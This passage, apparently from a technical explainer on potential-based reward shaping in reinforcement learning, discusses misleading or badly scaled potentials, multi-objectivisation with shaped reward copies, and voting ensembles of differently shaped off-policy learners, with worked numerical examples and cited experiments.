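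| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 7.4 |

Without shaping, the learner prefers the right-hand path from round 2. With the wrong potential it prefers the dead end until round 6.

This example makes learning easier by giving the learner equal experience of every move. An agent that always picks the higher Q-value and happens to go left first would never try the right-hand path, because its estimate for going left shrinks towards zero but never drops below the estimate for going right, which stays at zero. It would need occasional random moves to discover its mistake.

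Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, measured this kind of harm in a maze where an agent collects flags and carries them to an exit, earning a reward of 100 for each flag. A planning program produced a list of steps, such as entering a room and taking its flag. The potential was the latest step's position in the list, multiplied by a scaling factor.

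The researchers then gave the planner information about flags that did not exist. A false flag sends the agent to the wrong room and cuts off later guidance. Every later step in the plan assumes that the agent holds the flag, so the agent can never match any of those steps. With one, two or three false flags, the agent performed below the optimum throughout 50,000 episodes, even though the shaping was potential-based.

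Efthymiadis and colleagues let the agent correct a flawed plan. When the agent kept failing to find a flag, it searched the room square by square. If the flag was missing, the program made a new plan without it. The agent performed poorly for a few hundred episodes, then earned as much reward as an agent with a correct plan. The search required a simulator that could return the agent to earlier positions, and the method could correct only plans that included nonexistent flags. The comparison did not include an unshaped agent, but they cite earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko in which a flawed plan was sometimes worse than no plan.

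An automatically generated potential can also do harm. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping learning agents within safety rules, tested such a potential in a single gridworld. With the paper's own method, this shaping made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a second algorithm, the agent learned the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. Another form of shaping, based on cycles through the task's rules, helped both algorithms.

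### Why scale matters

The dead-end example also shows the effect of the potential's scale. If the potential at L is 2 instead of 20, the learner prefers the right-hand path from round 2, as it would without shaping. If the potential is 200, it prefers the dead end until round 47. The learner eventually follows the main reward in every case, but a large potential outweighs that reward while the estimates are still poor.

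Even a correct potential can be too large. Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper limit from the rule that terminal states have zero potential. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and the cell next to it has a potential of 5. Entering the goal then gives a shaped reward of 1 − 5 = −4. If the Q-values started at zero, the agent's first success gives the winning move a negative value. To avoid this, the potential must stay between 0 and 1 in such a task. Efthymiadis and colleagues similarly set their scaling factor so that the last step of the plan had a potential equal to the maximum reward.

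Large potentials also make the shaping reward negative for small improvements. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to 50.4 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104. The potential would have to rise by more than about 0.5 for the shaping reward to be positive. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large relative to the current level.

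The theory offers little help in finding the best scale for a deep learner. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a number η, as the potential. Across 40 Atari games, an η of about 2 worked better overall than smaller or larger values, but at γ = 0.99 the paper's convergence proof covers positive values of η only up to about 0.005. The best η also varied by game, and the paper's game-by-game comparison uses whichever η scored highest in each, which biases the comparison in the method's favour. Where testing scales one at a time is impractical, a designer can train an ensemble with many scales at once.

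### Adding a constant to the potential

Shaping can fail even when the potential is V\*, the optimal value function. Müller and Kudenko used this potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. A learner that started at 0 soon found the route, but learners that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. A high start makes each action the agent tries look worse than the untried ones, so the agent has to try them all. A low start can make the first action it tries look better than the others, even if that action is wrong.

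The reason lies in the first update. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, a move raises its own estimate only when

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

Shaping guides the agent from the beginning only if the total reward is above this threshold for good moves and below it for bad ones. A constant main reward can put all moves on the same side. In mountain car, with r = −1 and Q₀ = 0, a good move that earns a small positive shaping reward still has a negative total, which is below the threshold.

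Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. At γ = 0.99, a constant of −100 adds 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 to each ordinary step, which cancels the −1. The final step into the goal gains 100. The discounted total of these additions over a run is 100 however long the car takes, so the best policy does not change.

In the ideal theory, the constant therefore doesn't change the solution. But by Wiewiora's equivalence, it lowers the starting Q-values to −100, the return of a car that never reaches the goal. Ordinary steps then no longer lower every estimate, and the potential determines which moves look promising.

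The constant strongly affected how well DQN learned. In mountain car, with speed as the potential, only agents with the matching constant or no constant learned to solve the task reliably, and the matching constant gave the best policies. In cart pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns +1 per step, the constant has to shift the reward in the opposite direction. Agents whose constant reduced the reward per step or left it unchanged learned faster than an unshaped agent, while those whose constant increased it scored close to zero.

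Shifting the potential by a constant has a side effect when episodes have a time limit. The potential must also be zero at the cut-off, so the agent receives the large final shaping reward wherever it is when time runs out. In a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step, some learners kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out. With the matching constant, runs either converged very quickly or failed to converge within 250,000 steps. Müller and Kudenko did not see this problem in their DQN experiments, but a neural network makes the constant harder to choose, because training on some states also changes the estimates for states the agent has not yet visited.

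## What is multi-objectivisation, and what does adding the signals together lose?

Multi-objectivisation turns a problem with one objective into a problem with several, in the hope of making it easier to solve. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, where programs search for solutions by repeatedly varying a set of candidates and keeping the better ones. In reinforcement learning, each extra objective can be a copy of the main reward with a different shaping signal added. The simplest way to use these objectives is to add them up, which merges their shaping signals into one.

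### The idea in evolutionary computation

When there are several objectives, one solution *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution dominates it, and the scores of all the Pareto-optimal solutions form the *Pareto front*. Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?*, give an example with three solutions and three objectives, where higher is better:

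| Solution | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 1 |

On the first objective alone, c is best. On the first two, b dominates a, but neither b nor c dominates the other. On all three, no solution dominates any other, so all are Pareto optimal and the search cannot use Pareto dominance to choose between them.

Losing comparisons in this way can help a search that is stuck. A hill-climbing program makes small changes to a solution and rejects any that lower the score, so it stops at a *local optimum*, where every small change lowers the score. *Helper-Objectives* (Jensen, 2004) recounts that Knowles, Watson and Corne proposed multi-objectivisation in 2001 to escape local optima. They took scores of the form A + B and treated A and B as separate objectives. Suppose the program is at A = 5, B = 5 and can move to A = 7, B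 = 2. The total would fall from 10 to 9, so an ordinary hill climber would reject the move. With two objectives, neither solution dominates the other, so the program may accept the move and later reach A = 7, B = 6.

In their experiments on an artificial puzzle and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), the split versions did better than comparable single-objective searches. *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions* later showed that splitting a score can only create plateaus of incomparable solutions, so a hill climber that keeps no archive of past solutions never faces more local optima after the split.

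Jensen kept the original objective and added *helper objectives* to it. His main test was job-shop scheduling, where a program decides when each machine works on each job. The original objective was to minimise the total time for all jobs, with each job timed from when work on it began until it was finished. Each helper was the time for one job. Suppose one schedule finishes two jobs in times 2 and 5, and another finishes them in 5 and 3. A program that recombines them might produce a schedule with times 2 and 3, which has a lower total than either. The helper for the second job keeps the program from discarding the second schedule because of its higher total.

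He ran each version 500 times on each of 24 scheduling problems, with equal computing time. The table gives the average total time as a percentage above the best known result, so lower is better.

| Helpers used at once | Average excess |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| One | 6.5% |
| Two | 7.4% |
| Three | 9.9% |
| One for every job | 16.7% |

Using one helper at a time, and replacing it at intervals during the run, improved the average on 20 of the 24 problems, and 16 of those improvements were statistically significant. With a helper for every job, no candidate in the population of 100 dominated any other, so selection had almost no basis for choosing between them. When Jensen limited the number of candidates with identical scores and discouraged pairing similar parents, the one-helper version improved further, to 6.1 percent.

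### An extra objective can help or harm

Brockhoff and colleagues proved that adding an objective can make the same problem much easier or much harder, depending on which objective is added. In their problem, a search starts from a random string of n bits and has to find the string of all ones, which has the highest score. Strings with a block of ones followed by a block of zeros, such as 1000, 1100 and 1110 when n is 4, all share the second-highest score. Every other string's score is the number of zeros it contains.

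The score therefore leads the search first towards zeros and then onto a plateau, where it wanders at random between strings such as 1000 and 1110. A simple evolutionary program needs on the order of n³ attempts, on average, to find the answer. Adding the number of ones as a second objective guides the search along the plateau towards the answer, and the multi-objective version of the program needs at most on the order of n² log n attempts. Adding the number of zeros instead guides the search away from the answer, and the time almost always grows exponentially with n.

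Combining two objectives can help even when each is hard on its own. Brockhoff and colleagues also paired the original problem with its mirror image, where the goal is a string of zeros. Each problem takes on the order of n³ attempts alone, but the program solves both in at most the order of n² log n attempts when it works on them together. On the first problem's plateau, the mirror problem's score counts the ones in the string, which guides the search towards the first problem's goal. On the mirror problem's plateau, the first problem's score counts zeros and so guides the search towards the other goal.

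A plateau poses the same difficulty as a sparse reward. Counting ones resembles a good shaping signal, and counting zeros resembles a bad one. But a bad extra objective in evolutionary search can change which solutions survive, whereas a potential-based signal can't change how policies rank by true return.

### Copies of the main reward

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2014) used this property in *Multi-Objectivization of Reinforcement Learning Problems by Reward Shaping*. They copy the main reward R m times and add a different potential-based signal to each copy:

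Rᵢ = R + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), for i = 1, 2, …, m

The agent now has m objectives, one for each potential. Brys and colleagues point out that copying the reward cannot improve learning by itself, because the copies contain no new information. The potentials add that information. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that designers usually find it much easier to think of many simple, imperfect rules of thumb than one complex, accurate rule, and this construction gives each rule its own objective.

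The theorem says that the new problem has a Pareto front with only one point, and that the policies at that point are exactly the optimal policies of the original task. The proof follows from the telescoping sum. Let V(π) be the main return of policy π from the starting state s₀. Provided that the potentials meet the usual conditions at the end of an episode, the return on copy i is

Vᵢ(π) = V(π) − Φᵢ(s₀)

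The subtracted number depends on the copy but not on the policy. If policy π has a higher main return than policy π′, it is therefore better by the same amount on every copy, and so it dominates π′. If their main returns are equal, they have equal scores on every copy. An optimal policy dominates every policy that is not optimal, and all the optimal policies share the same scores:

(V\* − Φ₁(s₀), V\* − Φ₂(s₀), …, V\* − Φₘ(s₀))

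That is the single point. If the starting state is random, the average potential of the starting states replaces Φᵢ(s₀), and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

In the three-cell task, entering G from B gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. For this example, the first potential is 3 at B, the second is 4 at A, and each is zero elsewhere. Going straight to the goal from A has a main return of 9, so it scores 9 on the first copy and 9 − 4 = 5 on the second. Going to B, back to A and then to the goal has a main return of 7.29, so it scores 7.29 and 3.29. If the two scores are plotted against each other, every policy lies on the same diagonal line, with the best at the upper end.

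This result makes the benefit harder to explain by analogy with evolutionary search. Brockhoff and colleagues note that adding an objective can affect a purely dominance-based search only if it changes which solutions dominate which. Jensen accordingly recommends helpers that conflict with the original objective in at least some places. Shaped copies never conflict in this sense, so a program that could compare policies by their true returns would gain nothing from them. A reinforcement learner has to rely on estimates that are wrong for much of training, and the choice of potential affects both how they are wrong and how quickly they are corrected. Any benefit has to come before the estimates converge.

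### Correlated objectives

Most problems with several objectives involve real trade-offs. Brys and colleagues give the example of forest management, where no single plan is best for the economic, environmental and aesthetic aims. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study shaping for tasks whose reward is a list of numbers from the start. Shaped copies belong to a much narrower class, problems with *correlated objectives*. Brys and Nowé (2014) write in *Reinforcement Learning on Multiple Correlated Signals* that one can "barely speak of trade-offs" in these problems, and the designer cares mainly about how fast the learner finds a good solution.

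The formal definition begins with a tolerance ε for each objective, which is the largest loss on that objective that the designer would ignore. Let S\* contain every solution that comes within the tolerance of the best possible score on at least one objective. The objectives are correlated if, for every objective o,

(highest score on o in S\*) − (lowest score on o in S\*) ≤ εₒ

So a solution that is nearly best by one measure must be nearly best by all of them. Suppose only two ways of timing a set of traffic lights come close to the best on either delay or traffic flow. The first gives an average delay of 38.5 seconds and the second 39, but the second lets slightly more cars through. The objectives are correlated if the city ignores differences of up to a second in delay, along with the small difference in flow. If the city cares about differences in delay as small as a fifth of a second,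 the same lights involve a trade-off. Shaped copies are correlated even when no difference is ignored, because their best policies are identical.

The definition covers only the best solutions, not how easy each objective is to learn from. Brys and colleagues showed how much ease of learning can matter in a simulation of four intersections, with a separate learner at each and 100 runs per method. Learners rewarded for reducing delay ended with an average delay of 38.9 seconds and a throughput of 1.72. Learners rewarded for throughput ended with an average delay of 55.3 seconds and a throughput of 1.46, so they did worse even on the measure they were trained on.

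A weighted sum of the two rewards performed the same at the end of training as the delay reward alone, at 38.8 seconds and 1.72, and accumulated about 3 percent less delay over all of training. But the researchers had tuned its weights to 0.04 for delay and 0.96 for throughput. Brys and Nowé observe that weighted sums usually need such tuning, if only because the objectives come in different units.

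### What a weighted sum does to the copies

Give each copy a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The copies of R then add back up to R, and the total is

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₘΦₘ

The sum is ordinary shaping with a single potential Φ, so it keeps the optimal policies. But the learner has only one set of Q-values, as it would if the designer had specified Φ directly. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a table-based learner given this sum behaves like an unshaped learner with particular starting Q-values.

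Two rules from the pursuit game, to get close to the prey and to keep away from the other predator, show what can disappear. Put all three animals in one row, with the first predator in column 4, the prey in column 10 and the second predator in column 12. Let the closeness potential be 40 minus the first predator's distance to the prey, and the separation potential its distance to the other predator. With γ = 0.9, and if the others stay still, the first predator's shaping rewards are

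| Move | Closeness | Separation | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the prey | −2.5 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Stay | −3.4 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Away from the prey | −4.3 | 0.1 | −2.1 |

The closeness signal favours moving in and the separation signal favours moving out by the same margin, so their sum does not distinguish between the two moves. The same is true in every cell on the first predator's side of the prey, because the two potentials always add up to 42 there. The predators are on opposite sides of the prey and should close in, but the sum gives the first predator no more guidance than the sparse main reward does.

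Changing the weights breaks the tie, but only by favouring one signal everywhere. With a third of the weight on closeness and two thirds on separation, the rewards become −1.97 for moving towards the prey, −1.67 for staying and −1.37 for moving away, so the predator has an incentive to retreat. Reversing the weights would make it advance, but would also weaken the separation signal in places where spreading out is better.

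The same thing happens with equal weights if the potentials have different ranges. A third rule in the game rewards the predators for approaching from opposite sides. Its potential is the angle between them as seen from the prey, which is at most π (about 3.14), while distances on the 20-by-20 grid can reach 38. In an unadjusted sum, a single step can therefore change a distance potential by almost a third of the angle's entire range. Brys and colleagues tested a version that divided distances by 40 and the angle by π. This gives the signals similar ranges, but it can't determine which of them should have more influence in a given state.

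A sum also hides whether two signals disagree strongly or are both uninformative, because the total can be equally flat in either case. An agent that learns separate Q-values for each copy of the reward keeps that information. It can then choose an action by a vote across the copies, or follow the copy whose estimates look most reliable.

### The grid and Mario experiments

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the equal-weight sum on two tasks. One was path-finding on a 20-by-20 grid, where they compared an unshaped learner with learners that used one of two shaping signals, or both. They measured the total number of steps the agent took during training, so a lower number means it learned to reach its destination sooner.

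| Shaping on the grid | Cumulative steps |
|---|---|
| None | 105,038 |
| Either signal alone | about 45,050 |
| Both | 43,826 |

Either signal alone cut the total by 57 percent. Adding the other saved less than 3 percent more, so almost all of the improvement came from using one signal, whichever it was.

In the other task, a version of the platform game Super Mario Bros., one signal rewarded Mario for moving right, towards the end of the level, and the other rewarded him for being higher up. Higher scores are better.

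| Shaping in Mario | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,670 |
| Right | 1,395 |
| Height | −462 |
| Both | 1,780 |

Surprisingly, each signal alone made the learner worse than no shaping, and the height signal made it much worse, but the two together beat the unshaped learner by 110 points. One explanation is that they correct each other. Mario has to jump over obstacles and make progress along the level, so a learner given a signal for only one of these may neglect the other for much of training. Both signals are potential-based, so they don't change the best policy, and the low scores reflect slow learning.

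The comparison changes two things at once, however. Averaging two shaped copies leaves the main reward at full strength but halves each signal:

½(R + F₁) + ½(R + F₂) = R + ½F₁ + ½F₂

The combined learner therefore received half as much reward for moving right, and half as much for height, as the learners that used each signal alone. A potential that is too large can slow learning even when it rewards useful behaviour, so part of the improvement may come from the smaller scale. Separating the effect of scale from the effect of combining the signals would require testing each signal alone at half strength and the pair at full strength. If the half-strength right signal also scored around 1,780, the height signal would have contributed nothing.

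This objection applies less to the grid result, since both signals worked well at full strength, but the gain from combining them was also much smaller. The two experiments show that adding signals together can work better than using any one of them alone, but they don't establish that having several sources of advice was the reason.

### Combined signals in simulated soccer

An earlier application, which Brys and Nowé describe as implicit multi-objectivisation, had already added signals together without treating them as objectives. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) trained players in a simulated soccer exercise where a team of keepers tries to keep possession of the ball in a small area and a smaller team of takers tries to win it. The takers learned when to tackle and when to mark an opponent. One shaping signal encouraged them to spread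 out. Another gave them roles, encouraging one taker to tackle and the rest to mark, though each could still learn to depart from its role. A third version combined the two signals.

With two takers against three keepers on a 50-by-50-metre pitch, all the shaped teams started far better than the unshaped team, and the combined signals gave the clearest early advantage. The unshaped team needed about eight hours of training to catch up. On a 40-by-40-metre pitch, the shaped teams again started better, but after eight hours the unshaped team was winning the ball significantly faster than any of them.

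With several learners, potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, but a game may have many equilibria, some much better for the team than others. Shaping changes what the players try early in training, so it can change which equilibrium they reach. Devlin and colleagues found that shaping could change the takers' final performance as well as their learning time. Their journal article, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, reaches the same conclusion for both sides of the exercise.

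For larger teams of three and four, the best signal was spreading out used alone, not the combination. The researchers had designed the roles for two takers, one tackler and one marker. With two or more markers, the role signal rewarded each one for marking but not for staying with the same opponent, so they kept switching. The combined signal also included the spreading-out signal, but the role signal had the larger weight and often overrode it.

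The best weights also depended on the setting. For two takers, the best weight the researchers found for the spreading signal was 3 on the 40-metre pitch and 0.25 on the 50-metre pitch.

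## How do differently shaped learners vote on an action?

A shaping ensemble keeps a separate learner for each signal and merges their preferences only when it chooses an action. If the learners vote, the designer doesn't have to find weights for the signals, which the soccer research required for each pitch.

### From one stream of experience to a vote

Harutyunyan and colleagues start with a list of potentials and a list of scales. Every combination of a potential Φ and a scale c gets its own learner, which trains on

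R + c[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

Three potentials at five scales make fifteen learners, and a sixteenth trains on R alone. Training and voting go as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, moves from s to s′ and receives the main reward.
2. The program works out what each of the fifteen shaping signals pays for that move and adds each amount to a separate copy of the main reward.
3. Each learner updates its own Q-values, using the action in s′ that it rates highest itself.
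4. When the designer wants an action from the ensemble, each learner votes according to its Q-values.

Off-policy learning makes the third step possible, so extra learners need no extra experience. Trying the fifteen combinations one after another, for 100 episodes each, would take 1,500 episodes, while the ensemble uses 100.

### Two ways to count the votes

In *majority voting*, each learner gives one vote to its favourite action. In *rank voting*, each learner ranks the n actions and gives n − 1 points to its favourite, n − 2 to the next and so on down to 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues take both rules from Wiering and van Hasselt's 2008 work on reinforcement-learning ensembles. The next table shows the results of both rules for three learners, compared with adding the Q-values.

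| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learner's Q-values | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second learner's Q-values | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Third learner's Q-values | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 11.2 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Majority votes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rank points | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Adding picks action 1, because the first learner's numbers are the largest. Both votes pick action 2.

Voting ignores the size of the gaps between action values, which helps when those sizes are misleading. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the true gap between two actions, so learners that have converged all learn the same gap. Here the gaps between the first two actions are 1, −0.2 and −0.1, so at least two learners are still wrong, and the largest gap may only reflect a shaping signal with a large scale. But voting also ignores large gaps that are real. If the first learner has correctly learned that action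 2 is disastrous, its vote still counts no more than another learner's slight preference.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose three learners rank the actions A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A wins the majority vote three to two, but B wins on rank points, seven to six. With only two actions, the rules always agree. In 2014, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that rank voting did better than majority voting in mountain car. In their 2015 experiments, its advantage was slight and not statistically significant. *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which doesn't use shaping to make its networks differ, reports that majority voting beat averaging the Q-values.

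Neither rule settles a direct conflict between two learners. In the pursuit game's row of three animals, the closeness signal ranks the first predator's moves as towards, stay, away, and the separation signal reverses that order. If two learners voted this way, every move would get two rank points. Without a third learner to break the tie, the ensemble would choose at random, which is no better than the flat weighted sum.

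### Why ordinary Q-learning can fail here

The car's position and speed are continuous, so a program can't store a separate Q-value for every state. Instead, it calculates Q-values from a limited set of weights, each of which affects many states. This is called *function approximation*. Combined with off-policy learning, it can make Q-learning *diverge*, meaning that the estimates grow without limit.

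For example, suppose a program with a single weight θ estimates the value of one move as θ and of the best move after it as 2θ. Neither move earns any reward and the second ends the episode, so θ should be 0, but it starts at 1. With γ = 0.99, the update for the first move has a target of 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, which is higher than the current estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises by 9.8 percent. The target rises too, so repeating the update raises θ again.

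Updates on the second move would correct this, since each one cuts θ by 40 percent. An agent following the learner's own policy would make the second move after every first move. But an agent acting at random may seldom make the second move, and θ grows forever if it makes the first move at least six times as often as the second.

*Gradient temporal-difference* methods allow for the fact that changing θ also changes the target. Each learner keeps a second set of weights, w, that estimates the error it should expect, and uses this to correct the update:

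θ ← θ + α[δφ − γφ′(φ·w)]

Here δ is the error that Q-learning would use, φ is the list of features describing the current state and action, and φ′ is the same list for the next state and action. In the example, φ is 1, φ′ is 2 and δ is 0.98θ. Once w matches that error, the bracket is 0.98θ − 0.99 × 2 × 0.98θ, or about −0.96θ. The weight now shrinks towards 0, even if the agent never makes the second move.

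Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) built *Horde*, an architecture made of many such learners, called *demons*. Each demon has its own reward and its own policy, and all of them learn from whatever the agent does. In one test, a wheeled robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. After 100,000 steps, all eight could do this almost as well as possible. Training a single demon on its own behaviour took about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about 200,000.

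Harutyunyan and colleagues use Horde for a single task, giving each demon a differently shaped reward. They argue that ordinary Q-learners would be especially risky in such an ensemble, because diverse policies differ more from the behaviour that generates their data. They know of no formal result on this.

Convergence is guaranteed only if behaviour stays fixed or changes slowly, and the estimates may still converge to poor values. Learning rates also matter in practice. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) saw no divergence among 795 predictions on a robot, but earlier runs with more aggressive settings had diverged.

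### Mountain car and cart-pole

The 2014 experiments compared the ensemble with its members in mountain car, once without the speed signal and once with it. The researchers had tuned the scale of each signal beforehand. The table gives the average number of steps per test drive over all of training, so lower is better.

| Learner | Without speed | With speed |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 336 | 350 |
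| Position | 310 | 303 |
| Height | 283 | 292 |
| Speed | not used | 159 |
| Ensemble | 211 | 169 |

Without speed, the ensemble of position and height clearly beat both of its members. It did about as well as position early in training, when position was the better signal, and about as well as height at the end. With speed included, the ensemble did not beat the best single signal. In the last fifth of training, it needed 162 steps and the speed learner needed 150. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this statistically significant difference arguably negligible.

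The 2015 experiments tested two ensembles of sixteen learners without this tuning. One used the scales 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 for each signal, all fairly close to the tuned values. The other used 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, as a designer who didn't know the right scale might. Neither differed significantly from the tuned ensemble of three over 1,000 runs, although their members varied much more in quality. The tuned ensemble had only matched the speed learner, so these results don't show that a vote over many scales can beat the best signal at its best scale.

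Voting helped make the wide range of scales workable, because a learner at scale 10,000 counts no more than any other. Averaging the same sixteen rewards would have given each potential a scale of about 700, seven times the top of the narrower range.

The second task was cart-pole, where the only main reward was a penalty for dropping the pole. One shaping signal discouraged large angles and the other discouraged fast rotation. Each signal was used at the five wide-ranging scales, which together with one unshaped learner made an ensemble of eleven. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the five angle learners voting together did much better than the average angle learner. The five rotation learners all performed alike, so voting made no difference. The full ensemble began better than either group and ended level with the angle group. Because the comparison was with the average learner in each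 group, it shows that voting beats picking a scale at random, but not that it beats using the best scale.

In *Multi-Scale Reward Shaping via an Off-Policy Ensemble*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) describe the result as the first practical shaping method that is "readily usable off-the-shelf". A designer would still need to do some tuning, because the experimenters chose the learning rates to suit the unshaped learner.

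### Shaping without guiding exploration

In cart-pole, as in mountain car, the agent acted at random throughout training, so shaping did not affect which states the agent visited. Researchers usually consider guiding exploration to be the main benefit of shaping.

The gains must have come from learning more from the same data. A shaped learner can learn even when the random car never reaches the goal, and its updates pass what it learns back to earlier states. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this faster *knowledge propagation*. As far as they knew, their results were the first evidence that potential-based shaping helps under fixed behaviour.

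Fixed behaviour suits a robot that must follow a safe routine while it learns and can use its new policy only afterwards. Most reinforcement learners, however, act on what they have learned so far. If the ensemble's vote controlled the agent during training, good votes might lead it to the goal sooner, and bad votes might keep it away from the experience that would correct them. These experiments measured neither effect. The agent's behaviour would also change with the votes, and the convergence guarantee would no longer apply unless that change was slow.

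### Are the voters independent?

*Multi-objectivization and ensembles of shapings in reinforcement learning* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2017) attributes the benefit of voting to diversity. Ensembles in machine learning usually get their diversity from different algorithms or training data, while a shaping ensemble gets it from different rewards, which the paper calls *diversity of evaluation*. All such ensembles rest on the assumption that their members make mistakes in different places, so that the majority is right more often than any one member. The paper argues that shaping ensembles can learn from fewer samples, and supports this with theoretical guarantees and a range of experiments.

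In mountain car, the car should always accelerate in the direction it is already moving, so we can work out where the signals go wrong. The table shows which direction each signal favours, based only on the next change in its potential.

| Phase | Correct | Position | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing up the left slope | left | right | left | left |
| Rolling back down | right | right | left | right |
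| Climbing to the goal | right | right | right | right |

Position and height are each wrong in one phase, but never in the same one, so a majority of the three is right throughout. Speed alone is also right throughout, which fits the finding that the full ensemble couldn't improve on it. Without speed, there is no majority in the first two phases because position and height disagree. The smaller ensemble's advantage there probably came from what its members had learned from experience, not from the signals alone.

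The general argument for majorities assumes that the voters' errors are independent. If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

So the group is right 78.4 percent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the group is right 35.2 percent of the time, which is worse than a single voter. A larger group magnifies both effects. Fifteen independent voters would be right 95 percent of the time in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

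The fifteen shaped learners in mountain car do not vote independently. Multiplying a potential by a positive number doesn't change which move raises it most, so the five learners that use scaled copies of the position signal start with the same preferences and the same mistakes. If learners with copies of the same signal always agreed, the ensemble would act as three voters, and its accuracy would be 78.4 percent instead of the 95 percent for fifteen independent voters.

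In practice the copies stop agreeing as they learn, because the main reward overrides a small potential sooner than a large one. In the earlier example of a dead end with a misleading potential, the learner first preferred the correct path in round 2 with a potential of 2, in round 6 with 20 and in round 47 with 200. A majority vote among those three would switch in round 6, when the learner with a potential of 20 does. A vote over scales therefore protects against extreme scales as long as the middle of the range is reasonable. The middle of the wide range in mountain car was 100, which is also the top of the narrow range. The experiment doesn't show how a vote would do with a range centred on a bad scale.

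Including several scaled copies of a shaping signal also reintroduces weights, because each copy gets a vote. If a designer included ten scales of position and only one each of height and speed, the position learners could win every vote on which they agreed. Similarly, two rules of thumb that mean nearly the same thing would give one idea two votes. The learners also share the same features and experience, so they all lack data on any part of the task that the random car never visits.

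Harutyunyan and colleagues expect a plain vote to work poorly when only a few signals at a few scales are useful. They suggest working out which learners to rely on in each state, for instance with the confidence measures that Brys and colleagues developed.

### Deep learning and the cost of more learners

Recent deep-learning research has studied diverse shaping and voting, though often separately. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) uses diverse shaping to train agents to cooperate with partners they haven't met before. It represents each shaping signal as a list of weights on environment features, and looks for weights that produce agents with varied behaviour. One method is to give a language model the code for the environment and the agent, and ask for weights that would perform well and produce diverse policies.

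Voting is also common among agents that differ in ways other than shaping. *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) lists majority voting and averaging as the usual ways of combining policies. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025) objects that such rules are static and ignore the situation. It instead uses a language model to select and combine weak agents according to current conditions in the environment. This addresses the problem of counting every learner equally in every situation, but running the agent then also requires running a language model.

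An ensemble of the simple learners used in mountain car needs little memory or computation. The program describes each state with ten overlapping grids of 100 cells, which gives 1,000 weights for each of three actions. Each learner stores θ, w and a third list that carries updates back to earlier steps. Each list has 3,000 numbers, for a total of 9,000 per learner. Sixteen learners store 144,000 numbers, which take about a megabyte. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of learners and the number of active features, here one per grid.

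In the robot experiments, White and colleagues ran their 795 predictions on a dual-core laptop in 45 milliseconds per cycle, less than half of the 100 milliseconds available. They later learned about 1,000 policies in real time. Only a fifth of the 795 predictions needed updating at each step, because the rest concerned actions the robot hadn't taken, whereas every learner in a shaping ensemble updates at every step.

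Neural networks need more resources, since sixteen separate networks take sixteen times the memory of one and roughly sixteen times the training computation. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes a more efficient design from research on exploration, in which several sets of Q-values share the early layers of one network. If the shared layers held 80 percent of the weights, sixteen learners would need four times the memory of one network. But the more layers the learners share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

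Instead of letting the sixteen learners vote, a designer could train them all in parallel and then test each one. Every run in mountain car starts from the same position, so one test run per learner might be enough to find the best one. When the speed signal was available, that learner would probably have done slightly better than the vote. Voting is more useful where test runs are dangerous or expensive, or where no single learner is best throughout the task.

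## How can an agent tell which signal to trust?

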